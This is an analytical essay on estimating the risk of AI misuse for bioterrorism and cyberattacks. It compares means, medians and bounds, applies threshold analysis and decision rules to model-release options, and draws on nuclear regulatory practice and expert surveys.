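*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers on existential risk rather than misuse. Their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

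The usual argument for the median is that a few careless or eccentric answers can't distort it. This helps when respondents have spent five minutes on a question about tiny probabilities. But the high answers may come from people who know of a danger the others have missed, and the median doesn't depend on how high those answers are.

Pooling can also make a range look too narrow. Righetti combined the 11 reviewers' estimates by taking the median separately at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Suppose three experts give 90% intervals of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 deaths. Righetti's method would give a group interval of 10 to 100, as if nobody disagreed. If each expert has an equal chance of being right, the 90% interval is about 1.5 to 650. The median is about 32 in both cases, but the mean rises from 40 to 150.

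Experts' estimates can also converge for different reasons. After the Active Site results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, of whom 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers became much narrower. Parry and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the trial results and to the forecasters having seen each other's answers. Only the trial results are evidence about biology, so if the range narrowed because forecasters saw each other's answers, it makes the estimate look better founded than it is.

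The median also depends on who is on the panel. Before the trial, the median virologist predicted that 40% of the AI group would succeed, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%. In the trial, 5.2% did. Parry and colleagues warn against concluding too much from one noisy result, but a panel with more virologists would have given a different median. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, similarly concludes that disagreement between groups of human experts makes even the human baseline uncertain.

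Some participants in that workshop wanted to test whether language models could replace the experts. On the existential-risk question, the models' answers had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, so the choice between the two hardly matters. The median and mean are close because the models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. Nobody knows whether the models agree because they are right or because their training was similar.

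### Why nuclear regulators use the mean

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an explicit rule. A nuclear plant operator that wants to change something its licence depends on can support the request with an estimate of the added risk. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, gives numerical guidelines for this estimate.

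The guidelines limit how often a reactor's core may suffer damage. If a change adds less than one in a million per reactor per year to that frequency, the NRC will consider it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk. If it adds between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator also has to show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC doesn't normally consider larger increases. Similar limits, ten times stricter, apply to accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early.

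The figure to compare with these limits is the mean of the distribution, calculated after carrying the uncertainty in the inputs through the model. The NRC's reason is that the guidelines were developed with means in view. The same reasoning applies to any criterion, because whoever sets a limit has some figure in mind, and using a different one changes how strict the limit is. If an estimate has a 250-fold interval, its mean is about four times its median, so a limit of 10,000 deaths on the mean is equivalent to a limit of about 2,400 on the median.

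The guide also describes a way to get the mean wrong. Suppose an accident happens only if two identical pumps both fail, and the analyst is unsure of their failure rate. If the rate is high for one pump, it is high for the other, so a simulation that draws the two rates separately underestimates the mean. With a hundredfold interval for the rate, the true mean is seven times the simulated one.

Misuse estimates could have a similar problem. Righetti found that raising science graduates' laboratory success rate alone to 10% would leave the toll below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their attempt rate alone to one in a million would leave it below 33,000. Doing both would bring it above 100,000. If an AI that makes attacks easier also makes them more tempting, the two rates will tend to be high together, and a simulation that treats them as independent will underestimate the mean. This correlation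 hardly changes the median, and doesn't change it at all in the lognormal case, so checking the median wouldn't reveal the problem.

The NRC uses the mean to account for uncertainty about inputs, such as how often a valve fails. For uncertainty about whether the model itself is right, the operator also has to try reasonable alternative assumptions and show that the result would stay within the guidelines. The NRC calls the numerical limits "indicative", deliberately blurs the lines between the regions, and examines a request more closely as the estimate approaches them.

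The nuclear rule is hard to copy directly for two reasons. First, operators have records of how often pumps and valves fail, while nobody has records of epidemics that lone attackers caused. Second, the NRC's limits are on the frequency of accidents, so the estimate doesn't have to include the number of deaths, which is often the most uncertain step.

A criterion for AI misuse could also limit the yearly chance of an epidemic of a given size, rather than deaths. Righetti's interval is narrower for that chance than for deaths, and a lognormal fit gives a mean 2.5 times the median, compared with about four times for deaths. The choice between mean and median would then matter less, but the criterion would no longer distinguish a bad epidemic from a catastrophic one.

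### The case against each figure

The main objection to the mean is that it depends on a tail that nobody has measured. In the dollar example, the estimator gives outcomes above $1 trillion a 5% chance, and they contribute $107 billion of the $266 billion mean. Their average of about $2.1 trillion comes from the assumed lognormal shape, not from the published interval. If they were all $1 trillion, the mean would be $209 billion, and if they averaged $5 trillion, it would be $409 billion. For a lognormal, more than half of the mean comes from above the interval when the interval is wider than about 220-fold, as Righetti's death range is.

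The formula can even get the direction of a change wrong. Righetti's six expert reviewers, as a group, gave a baseline of 5,000 deaths a year, with a range of 58 to 237,000. With the new AI capability, they gave 7,000, with a range of 500 to 550,000. All three figures are higher with AI, but when a lognormal is fitted to each full range, the mean falls from 122,000 to 67,000.

This happens because the experts were very unsure how small the baseline risk might be. The low end of their range widens the fitted distribution in both directions, which adds an upper tail they never described. Fitting only the median and the top of the range gives 78,000 and 236,000, which at least puts the two in a sensible order. An analyst with the simulation results should take the mean directly from them. An analyst with only the published percentiles should fit the upper half and treat the result as a rough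 guide.

The mean is probably less reliable for more capable models, which are the ones that matter most. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the human experts' distributions for one ransomware scenario became more heavy-tailed when the AI was assumed to be more capable, even after adjusting for their overall spread.

These are good reasons to report where the mean comes from, but they don't make the median a better choice, because the median leaves out the tail completely. If a new AI capability made the worst 5% of outcomes ten times as bad and left everything below $1 trillion unchanged, the mean would rise from $266 billion to over $1.2 trillion, while the median would stay at $100 billion. For a risk that consists mostly of rare disasters, a criterion based on the median ignores most of what people are worried about. A limit on total harm should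 therefore apply to the mean, with the share from the upper tail stated next to it.

Bounds have a different weakness because they depend on how cautious the estimator felt. In the method of Murray and colleagues, each expert chooses both a range and how confident they are in it. Two people with identical beliefs could give different ranges if one chose a 90% interval and the other a 98% interval. In the dollar example, that difference would move the upper end from $1 trillion to $2.6 trillion. An analyst can correct for this if the experts state their confidence accurately, but people may not know how confident they are. Some of Righetti's reviewers gave 90% intervals that didn't overlap, so at least one interval in each such pair must miss the true value.

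An upper bound also depends on how the analyst calculated it. For a product of six independent lognormal inputs, each with a tenfold interval, multiplying the upper ends of the inputs gives 1,000 times the median, a figure with only about a 1 in 36,000 chance of being exceeded. The 95th percentile of the product is only 17 times the median. If a developer reports an "upper bound" without explaining the calculation, a reader can't tell which method was used.

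## Testing whether the decision changes within the interval

The choice between a median, a mean and a bound matters only if it changes the decision. If a model would be too dangerous to release even at the lowest plausible level of harm, the developer doesn't need a narrower range or a better summary figure to decide. So it makes sense to check first whether the decision changes anywhere in the range. Such a change is called a *decision flip*, and the value of the uncertain quantity at which it happens is the *switching value*.

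Righetti's central estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is above the invented limit of 10,000. The estimate is proportional to the number of deaths per epidemic, so it drops to the limit if an average epidemic kills about 1.8 million people instead of the 2.5 million that the model assumes. The 1.8 million figure is well inside the range of 100,000 to 10 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average enough to change the decision.

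### The procedure

1. List the release options, including not releasing the model.
2. Put the estimate and the criterion in the same unit, over the same period and against the same baseline.
3. Solve for the switching value of each important input, with the others at their central values. If harm is a product, this is the input's central value × the limit ÷ the central estimate.
4. See where the switching value falls in the input's interval. If it falls outside, that input probably can't flip the decision by itself.
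5. Vary several inputs together, because two that can't flip the decision separately may do so jointly.
6. Repeat the test with another estimator and with another reasonable reading of the criterion.
7. Label each option. It is *robust* if nothing plausible moves it across the line, *sensitive* if something does, and *undetermined* if the criterion is too vague, or the inputs too poorly known, to put it on either side.

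Analysts who label a decision "sensitive" should also name the input that changes the decision, since more research on that input could help. A "robust" label is only as reliable as the ranges used in the test, and misuse ranges are often too narrow.

For step 5, it's better to vary two or three inputs, or to run a simulation and count how often the result crosses the decision threshold, than to set every input to its worst value at once.

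Doctors and economists have long used threshold analysis, which works out what an uncertain quantity would have to be for a decision to change. In 1980, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer used it to work out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient without further tests. US officials use a version called break-even analysis for security rules. They can't say how many terrorist attacks a rule would prevent, but they can work out how many it would have to prevent to justify its cost.

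Nuclear regulation has the most developed version of this test. The NRC's guide on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, accompanies the guide on licence changes whose limits apply to the mean. NUREG-1855 covers uncertainty about inputs, the model itself, and what the model leaves out. Analysts look for the "key" uncertainties, roughly those where a reasonable alternative assumption could change the decision. An operator whose result crosses a limit under such an assumption can improve the analysis, ask for a smaller change, or add safety measures and monitoring. AI developers could respond similarly when an alternative assumption changes their decision, for example by switching from a public release to vetted access.

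### Release options for a cyber-capable model

Anterola and colleagues did part of this test for cyberattacks. They estimated how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add each year under different release conditions, and compared the estimates with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53.

Lukosiute and colleagues (2026) start from the total harm of cybercrime without AI, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion in total. They then assume that AI adds 20% more phishing attempts and that 12% of the extra attempts succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate that a public interface adds $67.9 billion a year.

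For other release conditions, they multiply the harm from each type of attacker by an exposure multiplier. The table gives their results and how large baseline cybercrime would have to be for the added harm to equal $1 billion.

| Release condition | Added harm a year | With a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion | Baseline at which added harm reaches $1 billion | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
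| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion | $3.7 billion | Above, robust |
| Public interface | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion | $7.4 billion | Above, robust |
| Public interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion | $12.7 billion | Above, robust |
| Vetted users | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion | $1.6 trillion | Below, sensitive |
| Internal use | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | None plausible | Below, sensitive to theft |

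The first three switching values are below the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound on global harm. So no plausible baseline brings a public release under $1 billion.

Better defences alone don't bring the total below $1 billion either. The central estimate counts only AI's help to attackers, but defenders can use AI too. The researchers therefore tested cutting the harm from phishing, malware and other common attacks, which make up about 73% of the total, by 25%, 50% and 75%. These cuts lower the total to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion. Even if defenders blocked all the extra harm from common attacks, $18.25 billion would remain, mostly from attacks on large companies. With the lowest baseline as well, the total would be about $3.7 billion. Getting below $1 billion takes more extreme assumptions,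 such as perfect defence against common attacks and a baseline no bigger than the losses reported to the FBI.

Vetted access is a closer call. Since $1 billion is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, vetting has to cut effective exposure to below 1.5% of what a public interface would give. The multipliers for vetted access give about 0.5%, so the decision would flip if exposure were about three times that estimate. With a baseline of $1 trillion, the switching value halves to about 0.7%, and exposure only 1.6 times the estimate would flip the decision.

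But the multipliers are guesses by Anterola and colleagues. They run from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. About half the harm under vetted access comes from the groups that attack large companies. Their multiplier is 0.009, and if it were 0.047, the harm under vetted access would reach $1 billion even with the central baseline. Anterola and colleagues call the multipliers audit targets and say a real audit would need to measure things like how often impostors pass identity checks and how often users get around the model's refusals.

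The multiplier for internal use has a similar weakness. It is close to zero, although it is supposed to cover theft of the model. If thieves published the weights, the harm would presumably be close to the $135.8 billion for a downloadable model, so a yearly chance of about 0.7% of this happening would be enough to add $1 billion of expected harm.

The calculation also assumes that the higher success rates apply only to the extra attacks that AI brings about, but existing criminals would presumably use the same tools. If their success rates on the more common kinds of attack rose to the same levels, public access would add about $164 billion instead of $68 billion, and vetted access $0.82 billion instead of $0.32 billion. This change alone would not alter the decision, and neither would using a $1 trillion baseline. With both changes, vetted access would add about $1.6 billion, and the decision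 would change.

### What the cyber calculation leaves out

The calculation uses single values throughout. Anterola and colleagues vary the baseline but leave a simulation of all the ranges for later work. That omission probably doesn't affect the decision for a public interface. If the uncertainty is lognormal with a median of $67.9 billion, the top of the 90% interval would have to be about 4,600 times the bottom for there to be a 5% chance that the true value is under $1 billion.

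The width of the interval matters a lot for vetted access. With a median of $0.32 billion and a hundredfold interval, the chance of exceeding the $1 billion limit is about one in five. If the interval were wider than about 150-fold, the mean would be above the limit while the median stayed below it.

The result also depends oddly little on the model's capability. With GPT-5.5's success rate on the simulated network attack, which is a third of Mythos Preview's, the added harm falls only from $67.9 billion to $55.9 billion. With a model that never succeeds, it is still $49.9 billion. A developer that took the $1 billion limit literally would therefore have had to keep older models off public interfaces too. The proposed threshold doesn't rest on the dollar figures, so this is a problem only for the harm estimate.

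The biggest problem is that SB 53's wording applies to single incidents, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from small crimes. Only two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion per success on average. These are disrupting critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and compromising systems on a national scale ($10 billion). By the paper's estimates, AI would add about 0.0026 such successes a year, or roughly one every 380 years. It would also add about one successful attack on a widely used software supplier every three years. Those attacks would cause $500 million in damage on average, and some would exceed $1 billion.

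Even these rates aren't reliable, because Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline figures so that the ten rows would add up to $500 billion. The figures imply about seven attacks a year costing at least $3 billion each, which seems far too many. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that the 2017 attacks WannaCry and NotPetya cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, and describe them as plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

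The estimated risk from a public release exceeds an annual limit of $1 billion throughout the interval. But whether it exceeds the law's limit is undetermined, because the law does not put a number on "material". Anterola and colleagues say that nobody should use their figures in a release decision without independent validation.

### The bioterrorism estimate, by estimator and criterion

Changing who makes the estimate matters as much as changing Righetti's inputs. The table compares the 11 reviewers' figures and Righetti's with the two parts of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. As before, the minimum for the dollar part is $200 billion, and each death counts as $8.75 million.

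| Estimator | Deaths a year without and with the AI | Difference | Value of the difference | Thousands of deaths? | Hundreds of billions of dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 2,000 and 14,000 | 12,000 | $105 billion | Yes | No |
| All reviewers (median) | 2,000 and 8,000 | 6,000 | $53 billion | Yes | No |
| Subject experts (median) | 5,000 and 7,000 | 2,000 | $18 billion | Borderline | No |

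An estimate can meet the first part of the definition with less than a tenth of the deaths it needs to meet the second, because $200 billion is equivalent to about 23,000 deaths at this value per death. Righetti's own estimate would meet the second part only if each death counted for about $17 million, or if the epidemics caused another $95 billion a year in economic damage, which the death figures leave out. With means instead of medians (fitted to the median and the top of each interval), all three estimates would be above $400 billion.

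The first part looks fairly robust. Only the experts are near the threshold, and severe injuries count too, so an AI that caused 2,000 extra deaths a year from epidemics would almost certainly meet it. If Righetti's range of $10 billion to $1 trillion for the added harm is lognormal, the chance that the AI adds more than 2,000 deaths a year is about 89%, while the chance that the harm exceeds $200 billion is 31%.

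Righetti's central estimate exceeds the invented limit of 10,000 deaths a year, but those of the reviewers and the experts do not, whether or not one subtracts the baseline. A developer who consulted only one of these sources would not see that the decision depended on which one it used.

#### Why the differences need care

Because the "difference" column subtracts medians, its figures may be far from the median increase. Suppose that there are three experts:

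- the first expects 1,000 deaths a year without the AI and 7,000 with it;
- the second expects 5,000 and 6,000;
- the third expects 20,000 and 40,000.

The medians are 5,000 and 7,000, the same as those of the real subject experts, and differ by 2,000. But the three experts expect increases of 6,000, 1,000 and 20,000, so the median increase is 6,000. With the same two medians, the median increase could also be 1,000, for instance if one expert expected a rise from 1,000 to 10,000, another from 5,000 to 6,000, and the third from 6,000 to 7,000.

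The experts' figure of 2,000 is therefore weak evidence that they expect less harm than Righetti does. An analyst with the individual answers should subtract within each person's answer before taking the median. In a simulation, the analyst should run both scenarios with the same random draws and subtract draw by draw.

#### Criteria that the estimators agree on

A criterion based on the chance of an epidemic gives a more consistent result across estimators than one based on deaths. In the earlier example, the promise was not to raise the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. The central figures rise from 0.15% to 1.05% for Righetti, from 0.1% to 0.6% for all reviewers, and from 0.2% to 0.6% for the subject experts. These are increases of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 points, so by all three estimates the release breaks the promise, with an increase at least four times the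 limit. The increases differ by a factor of about two, compared with six for added deaths. Righetti's conclusion gives a range of 0.1 to 10 points for the increase, and even the bottom of that range reaches the limit.

The disagreement about deaths also matters less when the capability is more dangerous. In a second scenario, the AI can also help design a new virus that most of a government-appointed panel would expect to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. Righetti's estimate rises to 52,000 deaths a year (range 4,000 to 985,000), and the median expert's rises to 68,000 (range 3,000 to 1.1 million). Subtracting the baselines leaves about 50,000 and 63,000 deaths, or $440 billion and $550 billion. Both central estimates meet both parts of OpenAI's definition and exceed the 10,000 limit, even though the experts put much less weight than Righetti on the first scenario.

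This suggests that a developer can set safeguards for the second capability now, without waiting for agreement on the first. Research on the first should focus on what the estimators disagree about, such as how many people could make a virus with the AI's help. Righetti's central estimate is 981,000, and the median expert's is 350,000.

### When the ranking is firmer than the level

Often a developer only needs to know which of two options would do less harm. That comparison can be robust even when the amount of harm is very uncertain, because uncertainty that affects both options equally cancels out. In the cyber calculation, for example, the $500 billion baseline doesn't affect the ratio of expected harm between public and vetted access.

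Halstead and Righetti's worm study has more evidence on this. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers without the attacker breaking into each one, and the study covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They think the hardest part of making one is developing an "elite exploit", which is code that takes control of widely used software, on more than ten million systems, without the victims doing anything. Their scenario is an AI that enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, the scenario assumes that the model's weights are downloadable and that it has no safeguards.

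They ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Of 33 people invited, eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first round, in July and August 2025. In the second round, that winter, four experts and 13 superforecasters answered. Participants received a 16-page briefing without the authors' own probabilities, so that these wouldn't influence the answers. The survey asked for risk in two ways:

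- For a risk model, participants estimated how capable and how willing each of five classes of attacker would be. The authors supplied the damage per attack, $1 billion to $150 billion.
- Participants also estimated the overall risk directly, both as the chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 and as the total damage expected from such worms that year.

| Median answer | Without the new capability | With it | Ratio |
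|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of a $10 billion attack | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Superforecasters: chance of a $10 billion attack | About 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Experts: total damage | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| Superforecasters: total damage | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

The estimated levels of damage are unreliable. The risk model's 90% intervals span one to two orders of magnitude within each group. Two large worm attacks since 2009 imply about $1 billion of damage a year, but the median participants expected $10 billion or more even without the new capability. Halstead and Righetti find the higher figure implausible, because a few very large attacks should account for most of the damage, and there haven't been enough of them to support it.

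The estimate of added harm also depends heavily on the method. The risk model gives roughly $1–10 billion a year, while the direct answers imply $52 billion for the experts and $23 billion for the superforecasters. All of these estimates are at least $1 billion and far below "hundreds of billions" of dollars. A limit of $15 billion would fall between the two methods' estimates, so the decision would depend on which method was used.

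The ratio is much steadier, at about three to five for every group and question. In the risk model, expected damage is the chance of at least one major worm attack in a year times the damage per attack. That chance is one minus the product of (1 − *p*) over the five classes of attacker, where *p* is the chance that a given class launches a major worm that year. The damage range is the same with and without the AI, so its 150-fold width cancels out of the ratio. It remains in the difference, so the study supports "several times riskier" better than any dollar figure.

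The ratio is less steady in the bioterrorism estimates. Righetti puts the toll with AI at seven times the baseline, and the median expert puts it at 1.4 times. Both still consider the world more dangerous with the AI.

The survey also asked how two policies would change the risk of a $10 billion attack, compared with releasing the weights without safeguards:

- The developer keeps the weights private, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and protects it against attempts to get around the refusals.
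- Four large software companies and three vetted organisations that hunt for security flaws get an unrestricted version four months early. The public has only the safeguarded version until then, and the weights become downloadable afterwards.

The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both policies to reduce the risk, but participants disagreed widely about how much. They thought safeguards would mostly stop less skilled attackers, and sophisticated groups might steal the weights and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, and some thought the later release would undo much of the benefit.

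The ranking also depends on how far ahead one looks. Halstead and Righetti think better tools for finding and exploiting flaws would raise the risk in the first weeks or months, because users are slow to install fixes. After about 6 to 12 months, software makers could be using the same tools to repair flaws before release. Refusals keep the tools from defenders as well as attackers, so it's less clear that refusals lower the risk over several years.

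Even for 2026, a developer can't tell from the ranking whether the safer option is safe enough. To bring the chance of a $10 billion attack back to where it was without the new capability, a policy would have to cut it by about 71% on the median expert's figures and 67% on the median superforecaster's. So a developer can be fairly confident that either policy is better than an unrestricted release in the short term, but a claim that releasing under the policy adds no risk depends on a reduction that large, and the participants didn't agree on the size of the effect.

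## Choosing a decision rule when the estimate falls on both sides of the criterion

After comparing its release options, a developer may still not know whether the best one is safe enough, because the estimated risk ranges from below the limit to above it. More research might show which side of the limit the risk is on, but the release date usually comes first, so the developer needs a rule for deciding with the range it has. Statisticians, economists and engineers have proposed several rules, which can lead to opposite decisions about misuse risks.

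### Six rules and what they assume

A release's *net benefit* is its benefit minus the harm it causes. The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the *lowest expected net harm*, which is the same as the highest mean net benefit. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard argument for this rule in 1954, showing that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if averaging over a set of probabilities. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer call for AI developers to follow a version of it and halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. To apply the rule, an analyst needs a probability for every level of harm, including levels far outside the interval.

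An *upper-bound rule* allows a release only if the top of the interval is below the criterion. Raman and colleagues, who want thresholds to "err on the side of safety", recommend a similar rule. The analyst needs only one percentile, though it's one of the hardest to estimate.

A *cap on exceedance probability* limits the chance that harm goes above a stated level. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites, for example, tolerate an accident that kills ten or more people no more than once in 100,000 years. If the upper-bound rule uses the 95th percentile, a 5% cap is the same rule, because the 95th percentile is below a level exactly when the chance of exceeding that level is under 5%. The two rules differ only when the cap uses another probability.

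*Minimax regret* uses no probabilities. An option's regret in a given situation is the gap between its result and the best result available in that situation. The decision-maker finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which it is smallest. Savage proposed this in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative to choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The economist Charles Manski has since recommended it to planners who know the range of possible outcomes but not the odds. They still have to choose which situations to include, and if they include those from the 5th to the 95th percentile, that choice depends on the estimator's probabilities.

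*Robust satisficing* comes from Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option that meets it over the widest range of error in the best estimate. If the central harm estimate is $100 billion, an option's robustness is the largest factor *k* for which its result stays acceptable at every harm from 1/*k* to *k* times that estimate. The method requires a best estimate but no probabilities around it.

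Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out *robust decision making* in 2003. Analysts run each option through many plausible futures, look for the conditions under which the leading option does badly, redesign it and run everything again. They use probabilities only at the end, to work out how likely the bad conditions would have to be for a different option to be better.

### The rules applied to one example

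The following example uses Righetti's harm range of $10 billion to $1 trillion a year, which assumes no new safeguards. Everything else is invented. An open release, with downloadable weights, is worth $150 billion a year. A guarded release, through a public interface with safeguards, is worth $120 billion, and withholding the model is worth nothing. The safeguards let through a share *e* of the harm that an open release would cause.

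| Net benefit, $ billion a year | Harm of 10 (5th percentile) | Harm of 100 (median) | Harm of 1,000 (95th percentile) | Mean harm of 266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 140 | 50 | −850 | −116 |
| Guarded release, *e* = 10% | 119 | 110 | 20 | 93 |
| Guarded release, *e* = 50% | 115 | 70 | −380 | −13 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The mean assumes a lognormal distribution, as before.)

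For simplicity, the two rules that need a criterion use the same one, that a release should not do more harm than good. The exceedance cap allows at most a 10% chance of net harm. If several options meet the criterion, the developer takes the one with the largest benefit. For robust satisficing, the minimum acceptable result is a net benefit of $50 billion.

| Rule | Probabilities needed | Choice at *e* = 10% | Choice at *e* = 50% | Guarded release beats withholding when *e* is below |
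|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best median result, for comparison | The middle value | Guarded | Guarded | Any value |
| Lowest expected net harm | All of them | Guarded | Withhold | 45% |
| Minimax regret | None, only a list of cases | Guarded | Withhold | 26% |
| 10% cap on the chance of net harm | One exceedance probability | Guarded | Withhold | 20% |
| Upper bound below the criterion | The 95th percentile | Guarded | Withhold | 12% |
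| Robust satisficing | None, only a best estimate | Guarded, up to 7 times the median harm | Guarded, up to 1.4 times the median harm | 7%, to hold across the interval |
| Robust decision making | None until the last step | Guarded | Depends on the odds of harm above $240 billion | 12%, to hold across the interval |

At *e* = 10%, guarded release is the best option by the median, the mean, the worst case in the interval and regret. Its largest regret is $21 billion, at the bottom of the interval, where open release would have done slightly better. The largest regret is $140 billion for withholding and $870 billion for open release.

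At *e* = 50%, guarded release is the better choice only by the median. Its mean is negative, and its worst case is a loss of $380 billion. Its largest regret is also $380 billion, compared with $140 billion for withholding. Robust satisficing still ranks guarded release first, but only because withholding can never earn the required $50 billion. If the requirement were to avoid a loss, withholding would always rank first, because it would meet that requirement however wrong the estimate was. The last step of robust decision making gives a more useful answer here. If the harm is either $100 billion or $1 trillion, withholding is better once the chance of $1 trillion exceeds about 16%.

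None of these rules selects open release. Judged by the mean, open release at *e* = 10% would be justified only if openness were worth $239 billion a year more than guarded access, and the example assumes $30 billion. The real value is hard to estimate. *Beyond the binary* (2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models and had to infer them from related work, such as an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's GDP.

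### Why the argument moves to the safeguards

If the safeguards let through less than 12% of the harm, nearly all the rules favour guarded release, and above 45%, nearly all favour withholding. Between those levels, people who accept the same harm estimate can reach different decisions because they use different rules. They can find out how well the safeguards work instead of arguing about the rule.

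This question is easier to answer, because testers can measure how often people get past a model's safeguards, whereas no affordable study will show how many people want to start an epidemic. But there is little evidence on *e* so far. Righetti writes that filters on a model's inputs and outputs, filtered training data and controlled access can "substantially reduce risk", without giving a percentage.

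In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3% by default, 1.25% with AI help, and 0.4% with AI help plus stronger safeguards and DNA screening. The safeguards and screening therefore cut the added risk from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points, leaving about 11% of it, which is just within the limit for the upper-bound rule. But this figure is based on differences between medians, and part of the reduction depends on DNA screening, which an AI developer can't require by law.

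For open models, the figure is probably worse. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guesses in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that leaving virology out of the training data might cut the risk by only a factor of two or three, since a would-be terrorist could train the model on the missing material. That corresponds to an *e* of 33% to 50%. At 50%, a filtered open release would have a mean net benefit of $17 billion in the example, far below that of guarded release with good safeguards.

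An average value of *e* can also mislead. Skilled attackers do more damage and are better at getting past safeguards, and the participants in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected safeguards to stop mostly the less skilled. Suppose the safeguards let through 5% of the harm when the total is below the median and 50% when it is above. Because 92% of the mean comes from outcomes above the median, the expected harm is about $123 billion, not the $73 billion implied by the average *e* of 27.5%. Guarded release therefore fails even by the mean.

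Measures outside the model change every row of the table except withholding. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for targeting the physical steps of an attack, partly because this plausibly works whether or not models are open. Greenblatt thinks much better DNA screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. If better screening halved the harm, the mean net benefit of guarded release at *e* = 50% would rise from −$13 billion to about $53 billion.

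### Objections to the rules, and replies

An upper-bound rule can prevent every release once the interval is wide enough. Suppose the median harm stays at $100 billion but the top of the interval rises from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Safeguards that let through 10% of misuse would no longer be good enough, and the developer would have to stop all but 1.2%, even though the typical case is no more dangerous and only the uncertainty has grown.

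The best defence of the rule is that the developer should bear the burden of uncertainty, because it profits from the release and can afford research that would narrow the interval, while the potential victims don't profit and can't do the research. This argument is persuasive for uncertainty that research can reduce, but much less so for other uncertainty. A reasonable compromise is to use the mean for the harm and an upper bound for the safeguards. In the example, the developer would have to show by testing that the top of its interval for *e* is below 45%.

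The mean has the opposite weakness, because one guess about an extreme outcome can determine the decision. Adding a 1% chance of $100 trillion of harm, somewhat less than a year of world output, to the example changes guarded release at *e* = 10% from a net benefit of $93 billion to a loss of $6 billion, although the median hardly moves. Anyone can therefore argue against a release by giving some extreme harm a 1% chance, or for it by doing the same with an extreme benefit.

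However, an analyst who ignores the extreme outcome is also guessing, because that amounts to giving it a probability of zero. It's better to publish the guess with its switching value, here just under 1%, so that readers can decide whether they think the probability is above or below it. Collman and colleagues respond similarly to the worry that people would attack any numbers AI companies published. They say that such criticism is largely the point of publishing, and that NASA publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

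Minimizing the largest regret can also let an option that the developer would never choose change its decision between two others. Suppose that *e* = 25% and the developer is choosing only between guarded release and withholding. The largest regret is $130 billion for guarded release, at the top of the interval, and $117.5 billion for withholding, at the bottom, so the developer withholds the model. If open release is also an option, it would have earned $140 billion at the bottom of the interval. The largest regret of withholding then rises to $140 billion, and the developer chooses guarded release.

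Manski replied to this kind of objection in *Actualist Rationality* (2011), arguing that a decision-maker needs a reasonable choice from the options actually available, and that it need not be consistent with choices from sets that never came up. That seems right for a given set of options, but developers decide which options to include. Someone who prefers guarded release could add a reckless option to make guarded release look better. A simple precaution is to calculate the regrets with and without any option that nobody would defend.

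An exceedance cap ignores how far the harm exceeds the threshold. If one model has a 5% chance of causing $300 billion of harm and another has a 5% chance of causing $30 trillion, both meet the 10% cap in the example. The usual remedy is a series of caps that get stricter as the harm grows. The Dutch guidelines make the tolerable frequency a hundred times lower for accidents with ten times as many deaths. Bank regulators dealt with the same problem by switching from the loss that a bank would exceed in 1% of cases to the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Caps do have an advantage for biological risk, where estimators agree more closely about the chance of an epidemic than about the number of deaths.

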